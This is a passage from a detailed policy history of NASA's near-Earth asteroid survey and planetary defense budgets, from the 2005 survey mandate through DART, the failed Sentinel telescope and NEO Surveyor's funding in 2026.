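The law left out the bill's $20 million a year for the survey. Congress could still fund the survey without that provision, and $40 million over two years would have covered only a sixth of the cheapest system in the 2003 study. Losing the yearly budget request may have mattered as much. The bill would have required NASA to send Congress five yearly budget requests for the survey. The law required a proposed budget only once, in the first report, along with a recommended survey method and an analysis of how to deflect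 an asteroid.

### NASA's reply

NASA sent that report in March 2007, more than two months late. It recommended continuing the existing program and using other agencies' telescopes where possible, because NASA could not "initiate a new program at this time" under "current budget constraints."

The cost estimates in NASA's *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007) show how far the existing program was from the goal. They rely on two telescope projects that NASA did not control: Pan-STARRS, a planned group of four telescopes in Hawaii with Air Force funding, and the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope (LSST), a much larger instrument planned for Chile.

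| Telescopes | Share found by end of 2020 | Year reaching 90% | Cost to NASA (millions of 2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing surveys | 14% | Decades after 2030 | 4.1 a year |
| Shared use of Pan-STARRS and LSST | 83% | 2026 | 469.0 in total |
| The same, plus a second LSST only for asteroids | 90% | 2020 | 835.5 in total |
| The same shared telescopes, plus an infrared telescope in a Venus-like orbit | 97% | 2017 | 1,005.9 in total |

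The existing surveys did so badly because an asteroid's brightness depends on its area, so an object 140 meters wide is about 50 times fainter than a 1-kilometer object of the same material at the same distance. The cheapest option that met the deadline would have cost about $63 million a year from late 2007, about 15 times what NASA was spending. The estimated totals were well above those of the 2003 study, but they also included data processing, a program office and work on the objects' physical properties. NASA described them as rough.

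All the shares in the table refer to potentially hazardous objects, whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometers of Earth's. NASA asked Congress to narrow the goal to this group, which it estimated at 20,000 of the 100,000 near-Earth objects wider than 140 meters. The request was sensible because the other 80,000 posed no foreseeable threat, but Congress did not change the goal.

Scott Pace, whose NASA office had led the study, defended the decision at a House hearing that November. He argued that a delay of five to ten years added little risk because a 140-meter object hits Earth only about once in 5,000 years (Pace 2007, *Testimony of Scott Pace, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects*). The arithmetic is correct, since the chance of such an impact in a given decade is about 1 in 500. But the same calculation applies in every later decade, so it could justify putting off the survey forever. By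 the 2003 team's figures, a ten-year delay would also mean 2,700 more expected casualties.

Pace said NASA would be "pleased to implement a more aggressive NEO program" if the President and Congress directed it to, but could not put one ahead of its existing science and exploration missions. Congress had already ordered a survey in 2005 without funding it.

The committee's staff pointed out that NASA had not supplied the recommended option and budget that the law required. The B612 Foundation, a private group that campaigns for asteroid defense, made a similar complaint in *NASA 2007 Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Study, Final Report* and called the deflection analysis technically flawed. NASA had found that nuclear explosions near an asteroid would be 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods it studied. Critics replied that NASA had concentrated on unusually difficult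 cases, and that non-nuclear methods could deflect more than 99 percent of the smaller, more common objects.

### What each level of spending would buy

Congress then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how best to finish the survey. In an interim report in August 2009, the council's committee said that the administration had not requested new funds for the 140-meter goal, Congress had not appropriated any, and the existing surveys could not meet the goal. The telescopes in NASA's plan were not ready. Pan-STARRS had completed one prototype for its four telescopes, and LSST was far from fully funded.

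The National Research Council published its final report, *Defending Planet Earth*, in January 2010. The committee concluded that it was already too late for anyone to finish the survey by 2020. A space telescope working with a suitable ground telescope might finish as early as 2022 if the money came quickly. A large ground telescope alone could finish before 2030 more cheaply, if other programs paid for most of its construction.

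The committee also set out what three levels of yearly spending would achieve.

| Yearly spending | What it would pay for | Effect on the 140-meter survey |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys, radar observations and $2 million of research | Would never reach 90 percent |
| $50 million | All of the above, plus support for a large ground telescope | 90 percent by 2030 |
| $250 million | Ground and space telescopes, plus a mission to test deflection | 90 percent, with backup if one system failed |

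The $50 million level would be needed for only about four years, or roughly $200 million in all. The highest level would continue for somewhat less than a decade. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The National Research Council called the levels "somewhat arbitrary" and set aside its own independent cost estimates because the designs were too immature. The clearest finding was that the lowest level, more than double the existing budget, would have improved the research and kept the radars working but would never have completed the survey that Congress had ordered.

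The committee compared the spending to an insurance premium and left the country's political leaders to decide the amount. It cited an estimate that impacts kill slightly fewer than 100 people a year on a long-term average, though a single impact could be an enormous disaster. In *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate* (Clark, 2010), the committee's chairman, Irwin Shapiro, said that money "would flow like water" if there were a credible threat, but that it might then come too late.

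One of the committee's recommendations addressed the difficulty Pace had described. The committee wanted a research program on asteroid hazards that would not compete with basic science for money. As long as the search and missions to the planets were funded from the same budget, NASA's managers had good reason to keep the search small.

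## 2010 to 2019: how the asteroid budget grew about fortyfold

In February 2010 the Obama administration asked Congress for $20.8 million to search for asteroids in fiscal 2011, more than five times its request of the year before. By fiscal 2019 NASA was receiving about $157 million a year for planetary defense. The case for the work had hardly changed since Congress passed the 2005 survey act, so Casey Dreier looked for a political cause in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). Dreier is chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for this spending. The table shows Dreier's figures for each administration's requests and the money NASA received. DART is a spacecraft that NASA built to hit an asteroid.

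| Fiscal year | Requested ($ millions) | Received ($ millions) | DART's share ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | none |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | none |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | none |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | none |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | none |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | none |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | none |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 |
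| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 98.0 |

The 2019 budget was about 42 times the 2009 budget, an increase of about 4,140 percent. Dreier calls this "4200% growth," which is the ratio written as a percentage. Dreier later makes the same small error in giving 4,175 percent as the growth from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023. Prices rose by about a fifth between 2009 and 2019, so inflation explains very little of the growth.

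Spending on the search grew much less than fortyfold, because DART accounts for nearly two-thirds of the budget increase. Without DART, spending grew about sixteenfold, to $59 million, and most of that growth came early. NASA spent $40.5 million on the search and related research in 2014 but only $35 million in 2018.

### Asteroids as a destination for astronauts

In 2009 a committee reviewing NASA's human spaceflight plans for the White House called the program to return astronauts to the Moon "unsustainable." It suggested a more flexible plan that could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. In its fiscal 2011 budget request, the administration proposed canceling the Moon program. Dreier found that NASA, in the same request, justified more asteroid searching partly on the grounds that asteroids "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system." President Obama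 announced in April 2010 that NASA would send astronauts to an asteroid, and later that year he set 2025 as the target date.

The asteroids easiest for astronauts to reach are among those that come close to Earth, so astronomers searching for dangerous objects would also find possible destinations. NASA's managers had treated this search as a competitor to their exploration missions, but now it could help one of them.

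NASA also gave protection as a reason. The blog post *Update on NASA FY2011 budget and NEO funding* (2010) reproduces the agency's description of the increase as $16 million a year to speed up work on objects smaller than 1 kilometer, roughly the task Congress had set in 2005. Dreier notes that the request also cited the National Research Council's report on the survey. The final version appeared only in January, when the budget must have been nearly complete, so the council's interim report of August 2009 is more likely to have influenced the amount.

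Congress did not provide the money in the first year. Continuing resolutions held most of the agencies in NASA's bill at their 2010 levels into April 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2011). NASA got $7.8 million for asteroids. The administration asked again for fiscal 2012, and Congress appropriated the full $20.4 million.

For fiscal 2014 NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission. A robotic spacecraft would capture a small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, so it asked to double the search budget to $40.5 million. Dreier quotes the agency's explanation that the results "will support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid." Congress again provided the full amount.

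The two increases that Dreier connects with astronauts added about $37 million a year, a quarter of the total growth between 2009 and 2019. The funding continued after the astronaut plans were dropped. President Trump's first budget proposed ending the Asteroid Redirect Mission, ExecutiveGov reported. Spending outside DART fell by about $9 million in fiscal 2018, then rose by $24 million the next year.

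### Chelyabinsk and the 2014 request

On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 17 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had seen it coming. President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren (2013), in *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing*, reported that the explosion injured about 1,500 people and damaged more than 4,000 buildings. Holdren put the asteroid's mass at 11,000 metric tons and its speed at 18 kilometers per second, which gives its energy:

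½ × 11 million kg × (18,000 m/s)² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ joules, or about 430 kilotons of TNT

That is roughly 33 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. But the asteroid was far below the 140-meter minimum in the 2005 act, so even a completed survey might well have missed it.

The administration's request to double the search budget became public in April, two months after the explosion. Dreier thinks it unlikely that the explosion prompted the request, because the White House had already settled the 2014 figure by February. But Dreier does not cite a document showing when officials made the decision, and the budget came out about two months late that year, so they had time to raise the amount after the explosion.

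But other evidence supports Dreier. NASA justified the increase with the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a complicated plan that it could hardly have devised in a few weeks. Congress wrote the 2014 spending bill after the explosion and could have added money, but it gave NASA exactly what the administration had requested, as it had in 2012 and 2013. The budget then stayed level in 2015.

The explosion drew immediate political attention. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee began a two-part series of hearings on March 19. Holdren told the committee that the fivefold budget increase since 2009 showed the high priority the administration gave to tracking asteroids. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, said in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing* that the day's events highlighted "the wisdom" of preparing to send people to an asteroid. Both men were using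 Chelyabinsk to defend plans the administration had made before the explosion.

### A test mission for a laboratory in Maryland

The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, was the first mission to try to deflect an asteroid. NASA was discussing a similar idea with the European Space Agency in early 2013. NASA authorized early design work on DART in March 2016, according to its *FY 2020 Budget Estimates*, but did not formally propose the mission to Congress until its fiscal 2019 request.

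Congress gave planetary defense $10 million more than the administration had requested in fiscal 2017 and $26 million more in 2018, and DART's budget grew from $6.4 million to $41 million in two years. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory managed the mission. The laboratory was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft for studying the Sun, and had no other planetary mission of its own to work on next.

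This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the timing and the location, and Dreier does not quote any member of Congress giving it as a reason. Some members may simply have wanted a deflection test. DART also had supporters inside NASA. The spacecraft would carry a new ion engine from the agency's Glenn Research Center in Ohio, and NASA left the engine's cost out of its $313.9 million estimate for the mission.

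### What DART did

NASA chose to target a pair of asteroids that posed no threat to Earth. The larger, Didymos, is about 780 meters wide, and a moonlet about 160 meters wide circles it. A slight change in an asteroid's path around the Sun could take years to measure, but the moonlet circled Didymos about every 12 hours, so astronomers could measure a change in that orbit much sooner with telescopes on Earth. Hitting the moonlet would also leave the pair's path around the Sun almost unchanged. In the final approach, the spacecraft steered itself with a camera and navigation software.

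DART struck the moonlet Dimorphos at about 6 kilometers per second on September 26, 2022. The impact cut the time Dimorphos took to circle Didymos from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. That was a reduction of about 4.5 percent, whereas NASA had predicted a change of a fraction of 1 percent in its 2020 budget. The impact threw a large amount of rock off the surface, and the recoil from that rock added to the push from the spacecraft.

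The change in speed needed to protect Earth depends on how early a spacecraft arrives. As a simplified example, suppose that a collision makes an asteroid 2 centimeters per second faster or slower. In ten years, or about 315 million seconds, its position shifts by:

0.02 m/s × 315 million s ≈ 6,300 km

This is close to the radius of Earth. A spacecraft that arrived only one year before the impact would have to change the asteroid's speed ten times as much to get the same shift, so deflection depends on finding the asteroid early. The result from Dimorphos may not apply to every asteroid. Some are loose piles of boulders, and too violent a collision could break one into several dangerous pieces. For this reason, some specialists want to test the method on other kinds of asteroid, according to Undark's *It's not sci-fi*.

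### An office in 2016 and a budget line two years later

By 2014 the budget had outgrown the organization that managed it. In *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), the NASA Office of Inspector General found that one executive at headquarters, with no dedicated staff, oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards worth $20.5 million in fiscal 2013. The same person recommended who should receive the money and then judged the results. The program had no overall plan or cost estimates, so its managers could not tell the auditors how much money it needed. NASA had recently given the LINEAR search $6.5 million over five years, although LINEAR's ability to find asteroids had declined steeply.

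NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016 and put Lindley Johnson, who had run the search program for years, in charge. The agency's announcement, JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016), traced the idea to a 2010 task force of outside advisers and also cited the 2014 audit. One account gave the audit most of the credit.

Asteroid money had been part of a larger planetary research account. In February 2018 the Trump administration's request for fiscal 2019 proposed a separate Planetary Defense program, which would combine DART and the asteroid search at the same budget level as Mars exploration. Robert Lightfoot, NASA's acting administrator, told Congress that the request "effectively triples" funding for work on hazardous objects. NASA's later budget tables also list the fiscal 2018 money under the new heading, so some accounts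 date the line to that year.

Congress approved the increase in February 2019. *Final FY19 Appropriations* (Thomas, 2019) gives the total as $160 million, the figure in the House committee's report. Dreier gives $157 million, the amount the Senate had proposed.

The new budget line made it easier to keep the money after DART. In its 2020 budget, NASA planned to spend $150 million a year on planetary defense through 2022, even though DART's share would fall from $72.4 million to $9.1 million. That freed money for a second mission, and in September 2019 NASA announced that it intended to build a space telescope to search for asteroids. The program had also survived a change of president. The Trump administration kept it at $50 million in its first budget request and tripled that in its second.

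### Do outside events bring policy and inside needs bring money?

Dreier returned to this history in a 2023 presentation, The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, and summed it up as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding." The first line is broadly right but a little too strong. In 1994, a House committee asked for a survey in the same month that a comet struck Jupiter. Dreier also pairs the 2005 act with the asteroid Apophis, but the first version of that bill came before the asteroid was discovered. Chelyabinsk may have contributed to the creation of the 2016 office, which Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg describe in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* as a sign of growing concern about impacts. In the last two cases, the event helped people already working for a change.

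The line about funding fits the increases of 2012 and 2014, when asteroid searching served NASA's plans for astronauts, but it fits DART less well. Dreier concludes that growth came "mostly at the behest of NASA," yet in 2017 and 2018 Congress provided all funding above $50 million without a request. If Dreier is right about the Maryland laboratory, the need that mattered was a contractor's. It would be more accurate to say that funding grew when asteroid work helped people who already had influence over the budget. This is a reasonable interpretation but not a proven rule, since it rests on only three large increases.

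Part of the growth may have come from a general increase in NASA's planetary science budget that was unrelated to asteroids. John Culberson, a Texas Republican, took over the House subcommittee that funds NASA and pushed hard for planetary science, mainly because he hoped to find life on Jupiter's moon Europa. Thomas reports that the planetary science budget roughly doubled between 2014 and 2019, rising by more than $1.3 billion to $2.76 billion. If planetary defense had kept its 2014 share, it would have received about $80 million in 2019. It received almost twice that, so the general increase explains only part of its growth after 2014.

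The National Research Council's 2010 report gave NASA a technical case for spending more, and NASA used it. But the council could not make the administration follow its advice, and its report does not explain why the next large increase came in 2014. The 2014 audit explains the new office better than it explains the budget growth, since both big increases for searching came before the audit. Individual advocates also mattered, although the most persistent had been at work well before 2010. Johnson ran the search program when it received $4 million a year, and Representative Dana Rohrabacher had been pressing NASA since 1998. They had not been able to create an opportunity for more funding themselves, though they were ready to use one when it came.

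Public opinion is a weak explanation for when the asteroid budget grew. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 60 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and Pew had found much the same in 2018. According to Undark, asteroid monitoring ranked first among NASA's goals, while sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars ranked last. Yet the search for asteroids received its first large funding increases when NASA presented it as a way to help astronauts.

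## 2012 to 2026: a private telescope fails and a public one is built

In 2012 the B612 Foundation announced that it would use donations to build Sentinel, a space telescope that would search for asteroids. The foundation, whose chief executive was the former astronaut Ed Lu, had already criticized NASA's 2007 study of asteroid deflection. B612 estimated that Sentinel would cost $450 million. NASA's whole asteroid program received $20.4 million in 2012.

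Sentinel would circle the Sun in a Venus-like orbit and look outward with an infrared detector. Its mission director expected it to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects wider than 140 meters, the goal Congress had set for NASA in 2005, and many as small as 30 meters.

Wealthy donors have paid for observatories since the nineteenth century, as The Space Review's *A private effort to watch the skies* pointed out when the Sentinel project was new. Private donors also helped pay for Spacewatch's second telescope in the 1990s, but Sentinel would cost 90 times as much, and B612 planned to raise all the money privately.

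### What NASA offered

NASA supported the project through a Space Act Agreement, a type of contract it uses to cooperate with outside organizations. Both sides had signed by June 19, 2012, according to *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*. The agreement was to last ten years, and neither side would pay the other. NASA would let B612 use the Deep Space Network, its worldwide array of large radio antennas, to communicate with Sentinel after launch. NASA experts would also give technical advice and help plan the observations and analyze the data. This help was worth roughly $30 million, or about 7 percent of Sentinel's cost, according to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*.

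In return, B612 would send its observations to the Minor Planet Center and consult NASA before announcing any significant finding. It also accepted a schedule that had work under a contract with the manufacturer, Ball Aerospace, starting in November 2012, two design reviews by October 2014, and Sentinel's launch in December 2016.

NASA had good reason to welcome the offer, because it was going to miss its 2020 deadline and had no space telescope for finding asteroids of its own in development. When members of Congress pressed NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, about asteroid detection in 2013, he said of B612 that "they are doing what we need to do."

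### Three centuries of fundraising

B612 needed $30 million to $40 million a year. It raised roughly $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. At the average of those two years, paying for the telescope would have taken more than three centuries:

$450 million ÷ $1.4 million a year ≈ 320 years

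Even this is optimistic, because the foundation was spending money almost as fast as it came in. SpaceNews found in B612's tax filings that the foundation spent more than $1.5 million in 2013, including on salaries and consultants, and ended the year with less than $1 million in assets.

B612's goal of raising $30 million to $40 million a year was also too low for its schedule. At that rate, it would have needed 11 to 15 years to raise $450 million. To launch in December 2016, it had to raise the money in four and a half years, or about $100 million a year. Only a few very large gifts could have closed that gap, and none had arrived by the end of 2013.

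B612 compared its campaign to raising money for a museum or a university building. But museums have visitors and universities have graduates who feel some attachment to them, whereas people benefit from an asteroid catalog whether or not they donate, which tempts them to leave the giving to others. Congress had also made the search NASA's job, so a donor could reasonably expect taxpayers to pay for it eventually. Lu's own explanation was that money for large private space projects had always been hard to secure and predict.

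NASA's doubts became public in July 2014, when Lindley Johnson, who ran its asteroid program, told an advisory group that B612 had met none of its milestones. On August 13, 2015, after six months of discussions, NASA gave formal notice that it was ending the agreement. It said B612 had not started developing the spacecraft and that NASA could no longer afford to reserve funds for the project. By then NASA had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on it.

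That October, in *B612 Official Statement to NASA Following Canceled Space Agreement Act*, the foundation promised to continue and said NASA had invited it to return closer to launch. *B612 Studying Smallsat Missions to Search for Near Earth Objects* (Foust, 2017) reported that by June 2017 B612 had given up on Sentinel and was studying a group of five to ten small satellites that would look for asteroids too small for the official survey. It also planned to fund two postdoctoral researchers at the University of Washington. Projects of this size were much closer to what its donors could support.

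### Did Sentinel delay the public telescope?

While B612 was raising money for its Sentinel telescope, a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was trying to persuade NASA to build a similar one, the Near-Earth Object Camera, or NEOCam. Some astronomers worried that Sentinel was hurting NEOCam's chances. Timothy Swindle of the University of Arizona said that if Sentinel could not fly, it was "just a distraction." After NASA ended its agreement with B612, Mark Sykes, a member of the NEOCam team, said "the promise of something for free" had kept NASA from making a critical investment.

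B612's spokeswoman, Diane Murphy, replied that the foundation had announced Sentinel only because nobody else was solving the problem. She said B612 would "fully support" anyone else who built such a telescope.

The dates mostly support B612. The NEOCam team had proposed its telescope to NASA in 2006 and 2010, before Sentinel was announced, and NASA had not built it. *NASA Cancels B612 Sentinel Agreement and Then Picks JPL NEOCam*, from NASA Watch, quotes a *Science* magazine passage that described Sentinel as outside competition for NEOCam in the earlier of NASA's two most recent selection rounds. But Sentinel could have affected only the end of that round. In September 2015, seven weeks after giving B612 notice, NASA made NEOCam one of five finalists in the next round. That timing fits Sykes's argument, but NEOCam lost that round too, when Sentinel was no longer a serious prospect.

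Sykes's argument is stronger for the three years in between. NASA said in January 2015 that it was re-examining its "reliance on the private sector" for a survey from space, so it had evidently been relying on B612 to some extent. Without Sentinel, Congress or NASA might have felt more pressure to pay for a telescope. But they would still have had to find about half a billion dollars when the asteroid budget was $20 million to $40 million a year. Sentinel gave NASA an excuse to wait, but it probably did not delay the public telescope much.

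### Why NEOCam kept losing

The NEOCam team was competing in Discovery, a NASA program of relatively modest planetary science missions that capped each mission's cost at $450 million in the 2015 round. NASA gave each of the five finalists $3 million for a year of further study. It did not choose NEOCam for development but kept funding its design work.

A science competition was a poor way to choose a telescope for protecting Earth. Most NASA science missions are meant to answer new questions about the solar system, but an asteroid survey is mainly meant to find nearly all the dangerous objects, and much of that work is repetitive. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by NASA's Office of Inspector General, concluded that planetary defense had been at a disadvantage in mission selection, funding and research because it is an applied science.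 The report cited a NASA scientific advisory group that had linked the telescope's difficulty in being selected to scientists' low regard for such work.

NASA's plans after the competition support this explanation. In June 2017 Johnson said NASA was considering a smaller version of NEOCam that would find asteroids and measure their properties but leave out some of the more ambitious science. The competition had given the team a reason to include science that the survey did not need.

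The separate planetary defense budget let NASA bypass the competition and pay for the telescope as a protective mission. NASA announced such a mission in 2019, then reworked NEOCam's design in 2020 and renamed it NEO Surveyor. That September, the Inspector General recommended that NASA ask Congress for enough money to finish the 140-meter survey. In 2022, Congress passed a law directing NASA to prioritize the telescope and to report every year until it reached the 90 percent goal.

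### What NEO Surveyor will do

The telescope will observe from a point 1.5 million kilometers from Earth toward the Sun. Sunlight warms both dark and pale asteroids and makes them glow in infrared, so an infrared telescope can detect the dark ones that other surveys tend to miss and measure sizes more accurately. From space, it can also search parts of the sky that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground.

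NASA requires the mission to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 meters within five years, with a goal of 90 percent within 12 years. If the telescope launches in late 2027, meeting that goal would take until around 2039, almost two decades after the deadline in the 2005 law. The mission's target is also narrower than the law's, because NASA designed it around potentially hazardous objects even though Congress had never agreed to that limit.

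### How a shortage of money raised the cost

Planetary defense had its own budget line, but that did not guarantee it enough money. In fiscal 2021 NASA did not give the telescope project the amount it had requested. For fiscal 2023 NASA estimated that the project needed $174.2 million, but it received $90 million. The managers had to make a new plan, which NASA approved in November 2022.

| | Estimate in May 2021 | Commitment in November 2022 |
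|---|---|---|
| Design, construction and launch | $640 million | $1,362 million |
| Total, including operations | $896–991 million | $1,595 million |
| Launch date | February to June 2026 | No later than June 2028 |

The project concentrated on the instrument, which carried the greatest technical risk, and put off work on the rest of the spacecraft. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory then had to renegotiate its contracts with the two main suppliers, Space Dynamics Laboratory and BAE Systems. The new terms added $136 million to the cost, more than the $84 million shortfall in the project's 2023 funding.

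That still leaves most of the $600 million increase in the total to explain. The auditors attribute the growth to unstable funding, but some of it probably reflects a better estimate, since NASA made the 2021 estimate before completing a preliminary design.

Money remained tight after the new plan. A 2023 law capped most of the spending that Congress decides each year, and NASA gave the project no reserves until fiscal 2025. In March 2025 the expected cost of known risks exceeded the project's reserves, so an unexpected technical problem could have caused another delay. NASA planned to bring reserves forward from later years.

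The telescope has nevertheless kept to the 2022 plan. In May 2026 NASA was assembling and testing it for a launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape*. On October 26, NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component.

### One full-time civil servant

The Inspector General's audit appeared on June 24, 2025. By April of that year, astronomers had found about 45 percent of the estimated population of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide, up from 24 percent in September 2014, a gain of about two percentage points a year. At that rate they would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s, but it would probably take longer because astronomers tend to find the easiest objects first. This slow pace is the main argument for the new telescope and for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in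 Chile, the large ground telescope that NASA's 2007 study called LSST.

The auditors credited NASA with progress but were much more critical of its staffing. In 2014 a single executive had managed the asteroid program, and in May 2025 the Planetary Defense Coordination Office still had only one full-time civil servant, with a contractor to help. Part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three full-time employees. The office's budget in fiscal 2023 was $135.5 million, more than six times the program's budget a decade earlier.

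NASA's managers already knew about the problem. In July 2023 NASA's policy office drafted a report on the organization of planetary defense, but the agency never released it because its drafters expected resistance from senior leaders. NASA announced in March 2025 that it was closing the policy office. The planetary defense office wrote its own reorganization plan in September 2023, but nobody had acted on it by January 2025. One official told the auditors that the division wanted to give the head of planetary defense a more senior position, but that other positions came first.

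The auditors judged that the office had too few people to oversee all 42 tasks in NASA's planetary defense plan. Some other NASA offices that were supposed to help didn't know about their roles. Managers at two observatories said that overdue maintenance was hurting their ability to find and track asteroids, and the new telescopes would soon give them many more to follow.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

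In December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that appeared to have a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 meters wide. As with Apophis twenty years earlier, the odds rose at first. They passed 1 percent in January 2025 and reached 3.1 percent on February 18, which was higher than the peak for Apophis. A few days later, further observations all but ruled out an impact.

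NASA's rules require it to notify the White House, Congress and other parts of the government when any object wider than 10 meters has a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. It must also alert the United Nations, which coordinates an international warning network. This was the first time NASA had used the full procedure, as Kelly Fast, the acting planetary defense officer, explained in The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). NASA's acting administrator met with officials from other agencies. Many had started their jobs only weeks earlier, after the change of president, and needed the situation explained to them.

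The alarm drew political attention. Jared Isaacman, then the likely next head of NASA, wrote on February 14 that some science spending should perhaps fall but that planetary defense seemed "disproportionately underfunded." At a House hearing in May, Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, suggested that NASA should perhaps spend more on asteroids. Members of both parties supported the work, according to *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*.

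But there is no sign that the alarm increased funding. On May 30, just over three months after the odds of impact peaked, the administration proposed canceling OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already on its way to study Apophis. The mission was not part of the planetary defense budget, although its findings would be useful for deflecting asteroids. 2024 YR4 was also a poor argument for the main survey, because its estimated size was below the survey's 140-meter minimum.

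### Surviving the cuts of 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by nearly half. At the House hearing, NASA's science chief, Nicky Fox, said NEO Surveyor was "well-funded," but the detailed budget was not yet public. NEO Surveyor was on schedule, but that didn't guarantee its survival, because the administration was reportedly planning to cancel the Roman Space Telescope, which was also on schedule and within budget. Congress rejected the overall cut and gave NASA science $7.25 billion.

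The administration tried again in April 2026, proposing a 46 percent cut for fiscal 2027. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) counted 53 science missions that would probably end, but NEO Surveyor was not among them. AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists, reported that the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million in May to keep the telescope's launch on schedule. The committee also included $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

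| | NASA total ($ millions) | NASA science ($ millions) | Change in science from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | 24,438 | 7,250 | – |
| President's request for 2027 | 18,829 | 3,894 | –46% |
| House committee bill, May 2026 | 24,438 | 6,000 | –17% |
| Senate draft, November 2026 | 24,874 | 7,430 | +2% |

The Senate figures come from *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026). The full House had not passed its committee's bill by mid-November, and as of early December Congress had not agreed on a final amount. NASA was operating under a continuing resolution that expires on December 11. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026) reports that the White House sent Congress a list of requests for another temporary funding law on November 23. A further delay was likely, though both chambers proposed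 far more for NASA as a whole than the President did.

NEO Surveyor has now lasted through two changes of president, in 2021 and 2025. The 2027 request is weak evidence that planetary defense has become politically safe from cuts, because the administration also funded the Roman telescope and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan. Dreier notes that all three are near the peak of their development and due to launch within about two years. Canceling a nearly finished spacecraft wastes most of the money the government has spent on it, whatever its purpose. A better test would be whether an administration that wanted deep cuts in science also agreed to start a new planetary defense mission, but the 2027 request included no major new science missions.

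The budget line is also becoming a less reliable guide to what NASA is doing. Dreier found that the 2027 request left out many of the missions it would end, so outsiders could identify them only by comparing the request with earlier documents. NASA also reorganized its budget categories in 2026, too late for the Senate committee to use the new ones in its bill.

Even when Congress provides the money, fewer researchers may benefit. With two weeks left in fiscal 2026, NASA had awarded 1,188 new grants for basic research and was on course for its lowest total in 15 years, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2026* (2026). NASA was still distributing the money, but in larger grants, apparently in part because it was paying for future years in advance so that the funds would not expire. New administrative rules and the loss of staff who handle grants may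 also have reduced the number of awards. NASA also uses competitive grants for asteroid research, so fewer people could end up working on planetary defense even if its budget stays stable.

### What happens after the launch

In May 2025, NASA projected that planetary defense funding would fall 77 percent, from $346 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million in fiscal 2028. Most of the drop comes from the normal end of a construction project. The House committee's $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor would be about four-fifths of the projected 2027 total, and once the telescope is in space, NASA will only have to pay to operate it. The remaining money would continue to support the search from the ground.

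The projected $81 million is still about 22 times what NASA spent on asteroids in 2009, without adjusting for inflation. But the regular program has grown little since 2019, when planetary defense received $59 million apart from DART, the deflection test. Inflation would account for most of the increase from $59 million to $81 million. The large totals in between came mainly from building two spacecraft, one after the other.

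NASA has no third spacecraft planned, though scientists have suggested several. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a mission that could be sent quickly to inspect a small asteroid, as practice for a real threat. Others want more deflection tests. Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029, and scientists have urged NASA to send it two small spacecraft before then. The spacecraft are in storage, built for a canceled asteroid mission called Janus. Fox told the House hearing that NASA had looked for outside partners to help with an early visit and found no workable plan that did not require significant money of its own.

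According to the auditors, the planetary defense office could not write a realistic long-term plan without knowing how much money to expect, and NASA's science managers could not tell it how much to expect without a detailed plan. The auditors recommended a long-range roadmap for the program, but the office, which had only one full-time civil servant, would have to write most of it.

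## 1998 to 2008: foundations, anthrax and the first large biodefense budgets

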